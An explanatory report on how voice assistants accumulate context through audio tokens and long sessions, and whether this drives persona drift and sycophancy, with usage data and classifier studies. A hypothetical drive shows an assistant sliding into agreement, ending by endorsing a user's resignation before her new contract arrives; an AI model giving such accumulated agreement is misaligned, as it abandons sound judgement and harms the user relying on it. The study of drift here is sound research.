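# How voice interfaces change conversation length, context buildup and assistant drift

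## What voice assistants are and how talking could change them

A voice assistant is a program that a person talks to and that answers aloud. The first mass-market ones, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, mostly handled single commands to set a timer, play a song or give the weather. Current ones run on large language models, the same kind of system behind text chatbots, and a person can talk with them about almost anything for an hour or more. People use ChatGPT's voice features for hands-free help, to practise languages, to tell bedtime stories or to chat on the way to work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). OpenAI says more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, including those who only dictate messages.

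Text chatbots can change over a long conversation. An assistant that gave balanced advice at the start may agree with nearly everything by the end, or lose the manner its developer gave it. Spoken conversations could be more prone to this if people talk for longer than they type and so give the model more to process. This is an open question, partly because studies of how language models influence people have mostly used text, as Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues note in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026).

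As a hypothetical example, a woman has until Monday to accept a job in another city. At her desk, she types two paragraphs to an assistant about both salaries, the rents and what the move would mean for her partner. She deletes a complaint about her manager before sending. The assistant replies with a table and a short recommendation. She rereads it, sees that it assumes the wrong rent, corrects that, gets a new table and closes the laptop.

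The same woman might instead talk to the assistant in a car, with ninety minutes to go. She starts with "so, I've got this offer" and adds things as they occur to her. She gives one salary, then a different one. This time she mentions her complaint about the manager, which leads to two more. She interrupts one answer because she has remembered something. Nothing makes her stop before she arrives, and she cannot look up what the assistant told her twenty minutes ago. Chatbot apps in CarPlay, Apple's system for running iPhone apps on a car's screen, should not show text or images in response to queries, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT to CarPlay for Hands-Free Voice Conversations* (2026). By the end of the drive, most of what she has told the assistant is about the manager, and the assistant has only her account.

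### Turns, sessions, context and tokens

A turn is one contribution by the user or the assistant, and a user turn with its reply makes one exchange. In a text chat, the send button marks the end of a user's turn, but in speech the software has to infer where a turn ends. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), describes how a server divides continuous speech into messages for ChatGPT's chat history. The server uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor, and it treats the newest message as provisional until one speaker has held the floor for long enough. A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant while the user is talking does not necessarily become a message, but a substantive interjection often should. The number of turns in a spoken conversation therefore depends on a rule the developer chose, which anyone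 comparing it with a count of typed turns has to take into account.

A session is one unbroken stretch of conversation, from opening the chat or voice mode to leaving it. A single chat can contain several sessions. For example, Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* explains that muting the microphone in its voice mode keeps the session going without loss of context, while ending the session produces a transcript. The user can reopen the same chat later and continue by voice or keyboard. ChatGPT also allows this, so a "spoken conversation" may include typed passages.

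The context is everything the model takes in when it produces its next reply: the developer's instructions, the earlier turns and any stored memory of past chats. A language model does not ordinarily learn during a conversation, so the first ten minutes can influence the eleventh only through the context. This is why the context's size and content matter here. Uberti and Malkani write that the context "continuously grows" in a voice session.

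Models read that context in tokens. In text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Models that take in sound directly often represent it as a rapid stream of tokens, which uses up context quickly, according to *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), a test of speech models over several turns. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* lists 128,000 input tokens for the company's current voice models.

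### Cascaded and end-to-end systems

Developers have built voice assistants in two main ways. In a cascaded system, one program turns the user's speech into text, a text model answers, and a third program reads the answer aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and ChatGPT still offers such a mode, called Standard.

The text model in a cascaded system doesn't receive the sound, so "I'm fine" reaches it as the same two words whether the speaker sounds flat or cheerful. If the first program transcribes a name incorrectly, the text model works with the wrong name. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) argues that each handoff also adds delay and another chance to lose timing, context or conversational rhythm. OpenAI is selling the alternative there, but it also recommends cascades for some purposes. Its developer guide, *Voice agents*, presents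 cascades as useful because developers can inspect every stage. For example, they can store the transcript or run checks on the text before anyone hears it.

An end-to-end speech model, such as ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, takes in sound directly and replies without a separate transcription step. This avoids another program's transcription errors and allows hesitation, laughter and background noise to reach the model. However, *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such models can hold information about how a voice sounds without using most of it, so an end-to-end design doesn't guarantee that an assistant will respond to a trembling voice.

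A voice assistant's design affects how far research on text chatbots applies to it. The text model inside a cascaded system receives a long spoken conversation as a long text conversation, with looser phrasing and some transcription errors, so findings about text models should apply to it fairly directly. Applying them to an end-to-end model is an assumption that needs testing.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, complicates the division. A single speech model listens and talks, and it passes questions that need search or longer reasoning to a text model in the background. The delegated work reflects the text model's safety training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document released with it. Developers who connect their own text model also supply its conversation context, so the two models may not have the same history. If such an assistant starts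 to behave differently after an hour, it matters which model produced the reply.

### Interruption and hands-free use

Earlier voice modes took strict turns with the user. A small program called a turn detector used silence to detect when the user had finished speaking. If it treated a pause for thought as the end of a turn, the assistant cut the user off, and if it waited too long, the reply felt slow.

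Newer systems are full-duplex, meaning they can take in sound while speaking, so the user can interrupt with a correction and the assistant can stop. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) distinguishes interruptions, where the model should stop and respond to the new remark, from backchannels, small noises such as "mhm" that show attention, where the model should keep talking. GPT-Live also produces its own backchannels, such as "mhmm" and "yeah". This makes agreement slightly harder to study, because a spoken "yeah" may only mean "go on".

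A voice assistant does not need an end-to-end model to let users interrupt it. Frantzi and colleagues built an interruptible one for their experiment on persuasion, using GPT-4o to write the replies and a separate program to read them aloud.

Background speech, such as a passenger's remark, can also become part of the conversation. Google DeepMind advertises models that distinguish people addressing them from background chatter, but ChatGPT may still answer when people nearby are talking to one another, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*.

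Hands-free use removes most of the physical reasons to end a conversation. ChatGPT's voice mode keeps running while the user opens other apps or locks the phone, until the user ends it, force-closes the app or reaches one of the service's limits. Gemini Live can also continue on a locked phone. A ChatGPT setting starts a voice conversation automatically in CarPlay, and Microsoft gives drivers instructions for starting a Copilot voice chat from the dashboard or continuing an earlier one. A screen is often still available, and ChatGPT's Live mode shows the assistant's words in the chat as it speaks them. But someone who is driving or washing dishes will not be reading them, and the transcript left afterwards may not match exactly what either side said.

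### Drift and sycophancy

Drift is a gradual, unrequested change in an assistant's behaviour over a conversation. An assistant drifts if its answers become steadily more flattering without the user asking for this, but not if they become shorter at the user's request.

Persona drift is movement away from the character or role that the developer or the instructions set. A language model trained on large amounts of text can imitate many kinds of character, and developers then train it further to behave as one of them, a helpful and honest assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies departures from that trained default, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) likewise defines persona drift as gradual movement away from the personality that the provider specified. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026)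 instead measures departures from a role that written instructions assign for one conversation, in this case a student with ADHD. A model that slipped out of an assigned role and back into its ordinary assistant manner would count as drifting under Leins and colleagues' definition, but as returning to normal under Lu and colleagues'.

Sycophancy is sacrificing accuracy or good judgement to agree with or flatter the user. Suppose a user asks whether Rome or New York lies farther north, and the assistant correctly says Rome. The user replies, "No, it's New York, the winters are much colder." If the assistant then says, "You're right, New York is farther north," it has abandoned a correct answer even though the user gave no good reason to change it.

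Cases without a checkable answer are harder, and researchers disagree about what to count. Some count departures from the truth, others mirroring of the user's political views, and others excessive affirmation in personal matters. Frantzi and colleagues include replies that nominally disagree but soften the disagreement so much that they leave the user's view unchallenged. *FIGS* (2026), a test for multi-turn conversations, scores unwarranted agreement separately from genuine empathy, and criticises earlier tests for treating warmth, or any change of answer after an objection, as a failure. That separation is especially useful for voice. "That sounds exhausting" may be a decent response to a tired driver, and it does not commit the assistant to her opinion of her manager.

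Accumulated agreement is sycophancy that grows as a conversation goes on. Early in the drive, the woman with the job offer says that her manager kept her out of a meeting on purpose. The assistant replies, "Possibly, though it could have been an oversight. Could you ask her?" After half an hour of complaints, the woman says, "She wants me gone," and the assistant replies, "That does seem to be the pattern." Near the end, the woman says she may as well resign tonight, before the new contract has arrived, and the assistant replies, "After how she has treated you, that makes sense."

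Each step in that exchange is small. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes how such a sequence might sustain itself. In its account, agreement turns a mistaken claim into common ground, and continued agreement then prevents recovery from the mistake. But a sycophantic reply in the fortieth minute is not enough to show accumulation, because the assistant might have given the same reply in the first minute.

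### How talking could lead to drift

The argument that voice makes drift worse has three links:

1. People talk to an assistant for longer than they type to it.
2. Longer talk puts more material into the model's context.
3. More material in the context brings more drift.

Researchers have mostly studied these links separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

Whether people talk to an assistant for longer than they would type depends on their habits and on how length is measured. A spoken session might last more minutes than a typed one but contain fewer words, or it might have more turns with less said in each. Voice also suits very short uses. Someone with floury hands who asks for an oven temperature may be finished in ten seconds.

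More talking would usually mean more context, but how much depends on both the user and the software. A user may be silent for an hour of a ninety-minute drive. Developers can keep spoken replies short, as Frantzi and colleagues did by capping theirs at 125 tokens, and a service can condense the earlier part of a long session.

Leins and colleagues repeat a hypothesis from earlier work about why more context should bring more drift. In this account, the developer's instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows, so they have less and less influence on what the model produces next. Sycophancy may add to the effect, because training rewards models for replies that people find socially agreeable, and a long conversation gives the model more of the user's views to agree with. The hypothesis concerns how models process text, so if it is right, a typed conversation of the same size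 and content should cause the same drift.

Voice could also affect drift regardless of how long anyone talks, because speech may be harder for the model to track. Gosai and colleagues point out that a person typing can delete a mistake before sending it, while a speaker makes the correction aloud. The model receives all of "Book it for Tuesday, no, Thursday, actually leave it" and has to work out which parts still stand. A model that loses track of corrections may also lose track of an instruction or of what it said itself, and then contradict an earlier correct answer when the user questions it. Some of these failures would be drift and others plain errors, so a test has to distinguish between them.

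Voice could also affect drift by changing what people talk about. People do not dictate code or ask for a formatted table while driving, and they may say things aloud that they would not write down. OpenAI built separate safety tests for GPT-Live around what it calls the "distinctive ways that people use voice models". Lu and colleagues link persona drift to particular kinds of conversation, including those with emotionally vulnerable users and those that push the model to reflect on how it works. If spoken conversations contain more affective cues (signs of emotion or attachment, such as a pet name or a request for comfort), they could lead to more drift even when they are short.

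Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others. People might talk to an assistant for twice as long as they type, mostly to practise French verbs, without the assistant changing. Spoken sessions might also be shorter than typed ones but produce more drift because of what people say in them. Comparing spoken and typed conversations alone cannot distinguish these cases, since length, subject and form of input may all differ at once.

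## How speech fills a model's context

Google and OpenAI publish how their voice systems count and store speech, so anyone can estimate how much a spoken conversation adds to a model's context. These figures apply to the APIs (application programming interfaces) that other developers use to build voice products on the two companies' models. The companies' own apps, ChatGPT and Gemini Live, may use different settings.

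### What goes into the context

The context begins with the developer's written instructions, which can be up to 16,384 tokens long for GPT-Live, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*. Developers can also supply messages from an earlier conversation. In the consumer apps, ChatGPT's Live mode and Gemini Live can both use stored memory, which can add more text. The context may therefore contain thousands of tokens before the user speaks.

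When a user speaks to a cascaded system, only the transcript reaches the text model. An end-to-end model receives audio tokens, and their number depends on how long the person speaks, not how many words they say. OpenAI's Realtime API, which serves its turn-taking speech models, uses 10 tokens per second of the user's speech, according to OpenAI's guide to costs. Google's equivalent, the Live API, uses 25 tokens per second of audio, according to Google's *Start and manage live sessions*. Both normally leave out silence, though developers can change this default in Google's API, according to Google's technical reference, *Live API*.

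The assistant's replies also take up context. The Realtime API keeps each spoken reply both as audio, at 20 tokens per second, and as text, so a minute of the assistant's speech takes up more than twice as much context as a minute of the user's.

The Realtime API sends the model the whole conversation again for every new reply. In OpenAI's example, 100 tokens of instructions and a two-second remark from the user make 120 tokens. The assistant's answer adds 20 audio tokens and 10 text tokens, and the user's next remark adds 25, so the model starts its second reply from about 175 tokens. OpenAI charges for the full context each time, so the bill for a long session includes the opening remark dozens of times, although the context contains it only once. Adding up the input tokens of every turn would therefore greatly overstate the size of the context.

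Other material can enter the context without being spoken. In Google's system, video from the user's camera adds 258 tokens per second, about ten times the rate for sound. A developer using GPT-Live can insert facts or new instructions during the conversation, up to 500 tokens at a time. The text model that handles GPT-Live's harder questions runs separately and has its own context. Uberti and Malkani explain that ChatGPT's server gives that model the initial conversation context when the call starts, before the voice model has sent it any requests.

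The transcript on the user's screen is a poor guide to the size of the context because it leaves out the instructions, the inserted material and, in an end-to-end system, the audio tokens.

### Ten minutes of talk, counted in tokens

Suppose the woman with the job offer and her assistant take turns talking for ten minutes without a pause, at 150 words a minute. Together they say 1,500 words. A common rule of thumb is four tokens for every three English words, so the text model in a cascaded system would receive a transcript of about 2,000 tokens.

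In the Realtime API, the woman's five minutes of speech take 3,000 audio tokens. The assistant's five minutes take 6,000, plus about 1,000 for the text of its replies, for a total of about 10,000. Bakkum (2025) writes in *Developer notes on the Realtime API* that the service drops some audio tokens when it has a transcript, so the true total may be lower. At Google's rate, the same ten minutes take 15,000 tokens.

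For comparison, suppose that she types four messages of 50 words each and gets four written replies of 550 words each.

| Conversation | Words | Tokens (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of talk, as a transcript | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Ten minutes of talk, OpenAI's Realtime API | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Ten minutes of talk, Google's Live API | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Four typed messages with long written replies | 2,400 | 3,200 |

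The typed conversation has 60 per cent more words than the spoken one, but uses less than a third of the tokens that either speech API would use for the spoken one. This fits an estimate by a user on OpenAI's developer forum (*Realtime API pricing questions*) that speech takes about five times as many tokens as the same content in text.

The extra tokens encode the sound of the speech but add no facts or opinions. A sentence spoken at half the speed uses twice as many audio tokens.

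A longer session doesn't necessarily contain more words, either. If the woman drives for ninety minutes but she and the assistant speak for only ten, the Realtime API and Google's Live API would count about 10,000 and 15,000 tokens respectively, because neither counts silence. GPT-Live takes in sound continuously, and OpenAI bills for silence as well as speech while the model is running, so silence may also use some of its context.

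Who does the talking also matters. The woman's speech takes fewer tokens than the assistant's, so if she speaks for eight of the ten minutes, the Realtime API's count falls from 10,000 tokens to about 7,600. But the context then contains 1,200 of her words instead of 750. For sycophancy, how much the user has said about her own views could matter more than the total number of tokens.

### What happens when the window is full

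OpenAI's current voice models have a context window of 128,000 tokens, the same as Google's. This applies to GPT-Live and to the Realtime API models described in OpenAI's *gpt-realtime-2* and *GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini*. In September 2025, OpenAI's main speech model, gpt-realtime, had a window of only 32,768 tokens. Bakkum explains that reserving room for a reply left 28,672 for input. Continuous talk at the rate in the example would have filled that in under half an hour.

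When a Realtime API conversation grows too long, the service drops the oldest messages without summarising them. By default, it drops only as many as it needs to. Developers can add a summary themselves, and OpenAI's *Context Summarization with Realtime API* shows how to build a voice bot that does so. The service does not drop the system instructions, and they do not count towards any lower cap a developer sets on the conversation.

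Ordinary conversation may seldom fill the larger window. An hour of continuous, evenly shared talk is about 60,000 tokens, and according to Bakkum, the Realtime API limits sessions to 60 minutes. Unless images, search results or long instructions take up much of the window, the session will end before the service has to drop anything.

Google's Live API compresses the context only if the developer turns compression on, according to Google's *Session management with Live API*. Without compression, a session that outgrows the window may end abruptly, and Google warns that the model may also slow down or produce made-up information. With compression, the server by default acts when the context reaches 80 per cent of the window and cuts it to 40 per cent, according to Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API*. At 25 tokens a second, it would act after about 68 minutes of continuous speech and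 keep roughly the latest 34. Google says the server discards or summarises the oldest turns, although its technical reference mentions only discarding. The system instructions always stay at the beginning of the context.

In the forum post *Live API*, a developer reported testing context compression by running the same scripted audio conversation of about 25 turns twice, with compression set to start at 25,000 tokens. The context shrank visibly after that point in both runs.

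Google's documentation also gives a 15-minute limit for audio sessions without compression and attributes it to the context window. But 15 minutes of audio at 25 tokens a second is 22,500 tokens, less than a fifth of the window. Another developer reported uncompressed sessions of 27 and 51 minutes in the forum post *Gemini Live API*. The limit may date from models with smaller windows, such as the September 2025 preview model for which Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists a default of 32,000 tokens.

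GPT-Live cuts the context by much more. It summarises older history in the background, and when the context passes 90 per cent of the window, or about 115,000 tokens, a new copy of the model takes over within the same session. The new copy receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, if one is ready, a summary of older ones.

The user hears no break because, as Uberti and Malkani explain, the old copy keeps talking while the system prepares its replacement. Sessions also move between copies when OpenAI takes a server out of use, as Uberti explains in InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026), so a change of copy does not always mean a shorter history.

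How much of a conversation is lost in a cut from 115,000 tokens to 8,192 depends on what the tokens represent. If the retained history is text, it can hold about 40 minutes of continuous talk word for word, so the cut would mainly remove the sound.

| System | Context window | Longest session | Default when the context fills | System instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime API | 128,000 tokens in current models | 60 minutes | Drops the oldest messages, without a summary | Stay |
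| OpenAI GPT-Live | 128,000 tokens | Has a time limit | Keeps up to 8,192 tokens of recent messages and summary | Original ones stay |
| Google Live API, compression off | 128,000 tokens | About 15 minutes, according to Google | May end the session | Stay until the session ends |
| Google Live API, compression on | 128,000 tokens | No fixed limit | Discards or summarises the oldest turns | Stay |

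GPT-Live's rules will soon apply to nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT, because OpenAI is retiring the app's two older voice modes on December 11, 2026. OpenAI tells users that a call may end when a long conversation reaches its context limit, and that they can then continue in text or start voice again. Many users will reach a time limit first, because the Go and Plus plans allow three hours of Live in any 24-hour period. The most expensive Pro plan has no fixed time limit.

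### Leaving, resuming and switching to text

The context remains after a voice session ends, and the user can continue in the same chat. Something a user says in the car can affect an answer they read at their desk the next day. Even changing voices mid-conversation ends one call and starts another in the same chat.

Converting speech to text can change the conversation history, because the transcript may contain errors. It can also sharply reduce the token count. Ten minutes of speech that take 15,000 tokens as audio in Google's Live API take about 2,000 if only the transcript carries over, even though no words are cut.

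Developers have several ways to bring a conversation back, and each leaves the model with something different:

- **Resuming a session.** Google's Live API can restore a session with its context intact. The stored state lasts two hours for developers using the Gemini API directly and 24 hours for those using Google's cloud service. Developers have to turn this on, and most products with long calls will need it, because a single connection lasts only about ten minutes.
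- **Copying a stored session.** OpenAI lets developers start a new GPT-Live session from a saved one for up to 30 days, if they chose to store it.
- **Supplying the old conversation as text.** A new GPT-Live session accepts up to 128 earlier messages, with a combined limit of 8,192 tokens. Pydantic, which makes a software library for building AI agents, does something similar after a lost connection with several providers. Its library replays the earlier transcript, but any sound in transit at that moment is gone.

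Google uses "session" for the whole resumable conversation, even if it has a break in the middle. As the term is used here, a conversation with one break would be two sessions with one continuous context.

Session length is therefore a weak guide to context size. Someone who talks to an assistant for five minutes on each of twelve mornings, always in the same chat, may build up as much history as someone who talks for an hour in one session. Someone who keeps the same schedule but opens a new chat each morning has sessions of the same length, yet starts each one with little context beyond stored memory.

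### Too much history and too little

A long context could change an assistant's behaviour because the history outweighs the instructions, a hypothesis that Leins and colleagues repeat for text models. Whether audio makes this worse depends on whether the number of tokens in the history matters or only its content. After the ten-minute conversation, instructions of 1,000 tokens make up a third of the context if the history is a transcript, but only a sixteenth if it is audio at Google's rate. If the number of tokens matters, the instructions should lose influence much faster in an end-to-end speech model. The two versions should behave alike if only the content matters, since the words are the same. Tests that vary the length of the audio offer some evidence on this question.

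Shortening the context can also make the assistant lose what it said earlier. Suppose that in the fifth minute the assistant advises a user not to resign until she has her new contract in writing, and she agrees. More than an hour later, after the software has dropped that exchange, she says she wants to resign tonight. The assistant has no record of its advice and may not repeat it. To her, this would look like the assistant giving in, when the cause is the missing exchange.

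The software can also drop a user's own requests, such as "Tell me if I'm being unfair to her," along with other turns in the conversation, even though it keeps the developer's instructions. Instructions that a developer adds partway through may also be lost. Google applies updated system instructions for the rest of the session, but OpenAI promises only that GPT-Live's original instructions will carry over to a new copy of the model. OpenAI advises developers to keep important facts and confirmed actions in their own software.

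Shortening the history also reduces the risk that it outweighs the instructions. With GPT-Live, 1,000 tokens of instructions make up less than 1 per cent of the context just before it changes copies and at least 11 per cent just after. An assistant could therefore return to its intended manner just as it loses the record of its earlier advice. Developers might shorten a history on purpose to limit drift.

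But the software removes the oldest turns first, and if the assistant has drifted, those turns held its more balanced answers. In the turns that remain, it may already have agreed that the manager wants the woman gone. A summary might preserve the early advice, or it might record her complaint about the manager as fact.

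## What companies' usage data show about spoken sessions

How quickly speech fills the context matters only if people talk for long enough. Companies can check this in their telemetry, the usage data their products record automatically. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have given most of their figures in product announcements and interviews, and the figures measure different things.

### Published figures on length and use

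In May 2025, Google made camera and screen sharing in Gemini Live free for all phone users. Its announcement, *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*, described Gemini Live conversations as "five times longer than text-based conversations on average". Google did not say whether it had counted minutes, turns or words, or which users and dates the average covered. It credited the difference to new kinds of help, such as troubleshooting a broken appliance. Someone who points a phone at a washing machine while repairing it may keep a session open for half an hour and say very little.

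In late 2025, when Microsoft brought voice to the desktop and web versions of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, it reported that people interacted with Copilot "twice as much" by voice as by text. Microsoft defined its measure as the number of times a user prompted Copilot and received a response within a single session. It calls these turns, which this report calls exchanges. The figure covers work-related queries in the app's Work tab from October 27 to November 2, 2025.

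That week came before the desktop and web release, so many of the voice users were probably on phones and trying something new. Some of the extra exchanges may also have been corrections. If Copilot mishears a colleague's name, the user has to repeat it, which counts as another exchange.

Amazon compares Alexa+, its assistant built on large language models, with the original Alexa. Nine months after launching Alexa+, the company reported twice as many conversations, three times as many purchases and five times as many recipe requests. Amazon (2026) wrote in its announcement of the full US release that customers were interacting with Alexa+ "more than twice as much overall". Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice-president in charge of Alexa, put the rise in "engagement" at two to three times in an interview for TechRadar's *Alexa+ is 'just more delightful,' says Amazon's VP of Alexa and Echo*. Tom's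 Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* describes the same increase as a rise in how often customers use the assistant.

None of these figures measures conversation length or compares voice with text. People mostly spoke to the old Alexa too, and Alexa+ also offers typed chat on the web and in its app. Rausch attributes much of the increase to new features, such as booking a ride or a restaurant table, so people seem to use the assistant more often when it can do more.

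OpenAI's count of weekly voice users rose from 150 million in July 2026 to 250 million by November, out of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of remarks by an OpenAI product lead. Both counts include dictation, and OpenAI gave no session length with either.

The closest thing to usage data on the length of spoken sessions is an anecdote. Atty Eleti, who leads the ChatGPT Voice product, told reporters about having 30- to 40-minute conversations with the new voice mode on walks (Quartz, 2026). In a comparison run by OpenAI, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to the older Advanced Voice Mode. But the conversations were matched at five to ten minutes, so the test could not show whether people would talk longer with the model they preferred.

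| Product | Date | Published figure | What it counts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | May 2025 | Five times longer | Not defined | Text conversations |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | October 27 to November 2, 2025 | Twice as many | Exchanges per session | Text sessions |
| Alexa+ | Nine months after launch | Twice as many | Conversations | Original Alexa |
| Alexa+ | 2026 | Two to three times as much | "Engagement", not defined | Original Alexa |
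| ChatGPT | November 2026 | 250 million a week | People using voice or dictation | None |

Only the first two rows bear on whether people talk for longer than they type.

### Exchanges, words and minutes

People often type several questions in one message and get a single reply that answers all of them, while in speech they may ask one at a time. A spoken session can therefore have twice as many exchanges as a typed one without containing twice as much conversation. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, give this as a reason not to compare voice and text by number of messages.

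The example of the woman with the job offer shows how much the choice of unit for measuring conversation length can matter. In her typed conversation, she sent four messages and got four long replies. Her spoken one lasted ten minutes. Suppose the spoken one had 20 short exchanges, and that she types 40 words a minute and reads 240.

| Measure | Typed | Spoken | Spoken as a multiple of typed |
|---|---|---|---|
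| Exchanges | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Words | 2,400 | 1,500 | 0.6 |
| Minutes spent | 14 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Tokens, if speech becomes a transcript | 3,200 | 2,000 | 0.6 |
| Tokens, OpenAI's Realtime API | 3,200 | 10,000 | 3 |

A company could truthfully describe her spoken conversation as five times longer than her typed one, or as 40 per cent shorter. Microsoft's figure corresponds to the first row. Working out whether more material reached the model, and how much more, would also require the number of words per exchange.

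Time spent on voice and text is hard to compare because software records when someone sent a typed message but not how long they spent writing it or reading the reply. Phang and colleagues needed a common measure for an experiment with both voice and text users, so they counted the time between messages if the next one came within a minute, and 15 seconds if it didn't. Someone who spent three minutes writing a message would be counted as spending 15 seconds, and Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can underestimate typed use. If a company timed spoken sessions from start to finish and typed ones by a rule like this, voice would look longer even if people spent the same time on both.

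Spoken sessions can also continue after the user has stopped talking. If someone forgets to close a voice chat in Copilot's small on-screen toolbar, the software shows a warning after 30 seconds without activity and ends the chat 30 seconds later. But Microsoft says background noise might keep Copilot listening. A radio left on could therefore add minutes to an abandoned session.

An average also doesn't show how many people have long sessions. Suppose ten people each type for two minutes. When they use voice, nine talk for two minutes and the tenth talks for 82. The average spoken session is then ten minutes, five times the typed average, although only one person talked for longer than they typed. A figure like Google's could describe a habit shared by most users or the behaviour of a small minority. That minority may be what matters for drift, since only very long sessions come near the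 limits of a context window.

### Affective cues in voice and text

OpenAI has published more about what spoken conversations contain. Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used 25 classifiers to look for emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations. Each classifier gives a language model a question, such as whether the assistant's message contains a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie", and the model outputs yes, no or unsure.

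The classifiers work in two stages. Five broad ones first check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence on the assistant. If a relevant one is positive, narrower classifiers follow. Twelve of these check the user's messages, for example for requests for comfort. Six check the assistant's messages, and two check exchanges, for example to see whether the assistant asked a deeply personal question. If no relevant broad classifier is positive, the software skips the narrower ones and records a "no". This saves computation, but a single pet name such as "sweetie" in an otherwise practical conversation would not count.

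OpenAI first ran the classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Some were typed, some used the cascaded Standard Voice Mode, and some used the end-to-end Advanced Voice Mode. Most classifiers gave a positive result 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones.

Standard Voice Mode had slightly higher rates than Advanced Voice Mode on average. Phang and colleagues suggest that people were not yet used to the advanced mode, which was new. The text model in Standard Voice Mode received only a transcript, so the higher rates in voice sessions cannot depend on a model detecting emotion in the user's tone. They must have more to do with who was talking, what they talked about, how they phrased it or how long they talked.

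OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the conversations assessed contained no affective cues. A cue that is three to ten times as common in spoken conversations as in typed ones may therefore still be rare. If it appeared in 1 in 200 typed conversations, it would appear in 3 to 10 of every 200 spoken ones.

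These results are relevant to the possibility that voice affects drift by changing what people talk about, but OpenAI's classifiers don't measure drift or sycophancy. A conversation gets the same result for pet names whether the assistant used one in its first reply or its fiftieth, so the results can't show whether the assistant's behavior changed during the conversation. A user's request for comfort also doesn't show that the assistant responded badly.

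### How length inflates the counts

A conversation counts as positive if any message in it triggers the classifier. Longer conversations are therefore more likely to count as positive, even if people express no more emotion per message.

If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of *N* messages is 1 − 0.99^*N*. That chance is 3.9 per cent for 4 messages and 18.2 per cent for 20, which is 4.6 times as high. Conversations five times as long could therefore produce a difference within OpenAI's range of 3 to 10 times, even with no difference in content. If voice conversations had only twice as many messages, as in Microsoft's figure, the rate would not quite double, and length alone would not explain OpenAI's results.

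The same arithmetic applies to correct results. If 1 per cent of a user's messages ask for comfort, a 20-message conversation is more likely to include such a request than a 4-message one. The count needs no correction if the question is how many conversations contain a request for comfort, but it should be adjusted for conversation length if the question is whether people are more emotional when they speak.

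Phang and colleagues describe a correction in an appendix. It asks how likely a conversation would be to count as positive if it were only as long as a standard one. Let *N* be the number of messages that the classifier checked, *m* the number it flagged and *K* the length of a standard conversation. If *N* is at least *K*, the adjusted score is:

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *K* messages picked at random from the conversation include none of the flagged ones, so the score is the chance that they include at least one. Conversations shorter than *K* keep their original score of 1 or 0.

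If *K* is 4, for example, a 4-message conversation with one flagged message scores 1. A 20-message conversation with one flagged message scores 0.2, because a random sample of four of its messages would include the flagged one a fifth of the time. With five flagged messages, it scores 0.72. In the example of random false alarms, the 20-message conversations would now average 3.9 per cent, the same as the 4-message ones.

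The correction does not change the scores of conversations with only one or two messages, so they still have fewer chances to count than a conversation of standard length. The choice of *K* therefore matters most when one group has many very short conversations, which may well be true of text.

Phang and colleagues published adjusted scores for their experiment's comparison of light and heavy users, but not for their comparison of voice and text on the platform, so the 3-to-10-fold difference in the latter may include an effect of length. In the experiment, the pattern stayed much the same after adjustment, although the heaviest users scored relatively lower.

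The size of that effect is hard to estimate from outside OpenAI. For platform data, OpenAI used a variant in which the language model classified a whole conversation in one query. A long transcript still contains more text that could trigger such a classifier, but this variant doesn't produce separate results for each message, so the formula cannot be applied without running the classifiers again.

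### The heaviest voice users

OpenAI also followed a group of heavy Advanced Voice Mode users. Each day, it added the 1,000 users who had sent the most messages in that mode, and it kept them in the group for the rest of the study. It compared this group with a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users. Because both groups used voice, the comparison can show how heavy use differs from ordinary use, but not how voice differs from text.

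The heavy users triggered every classifier more often. For some classifiers, including the one for pet names, the rate was more than twice as high. OpenAI then looked at how these emotional cues were distributed among the roughly 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80 per cent of their conversations in English. Most of them rarely or never triggered most classifiers. The top tenth for each classifier triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

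A survey in November 2024 drew 4,076 replies from the two groups. Only a minority in each group considered ChatGPT a friend, and heavy users were only slightly more likely to do so. OpenAI could match survey answers to classifier results for about 400 heavy users, and among them, those who called ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations with affective cues. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it would have missed anyone who never opened the site.

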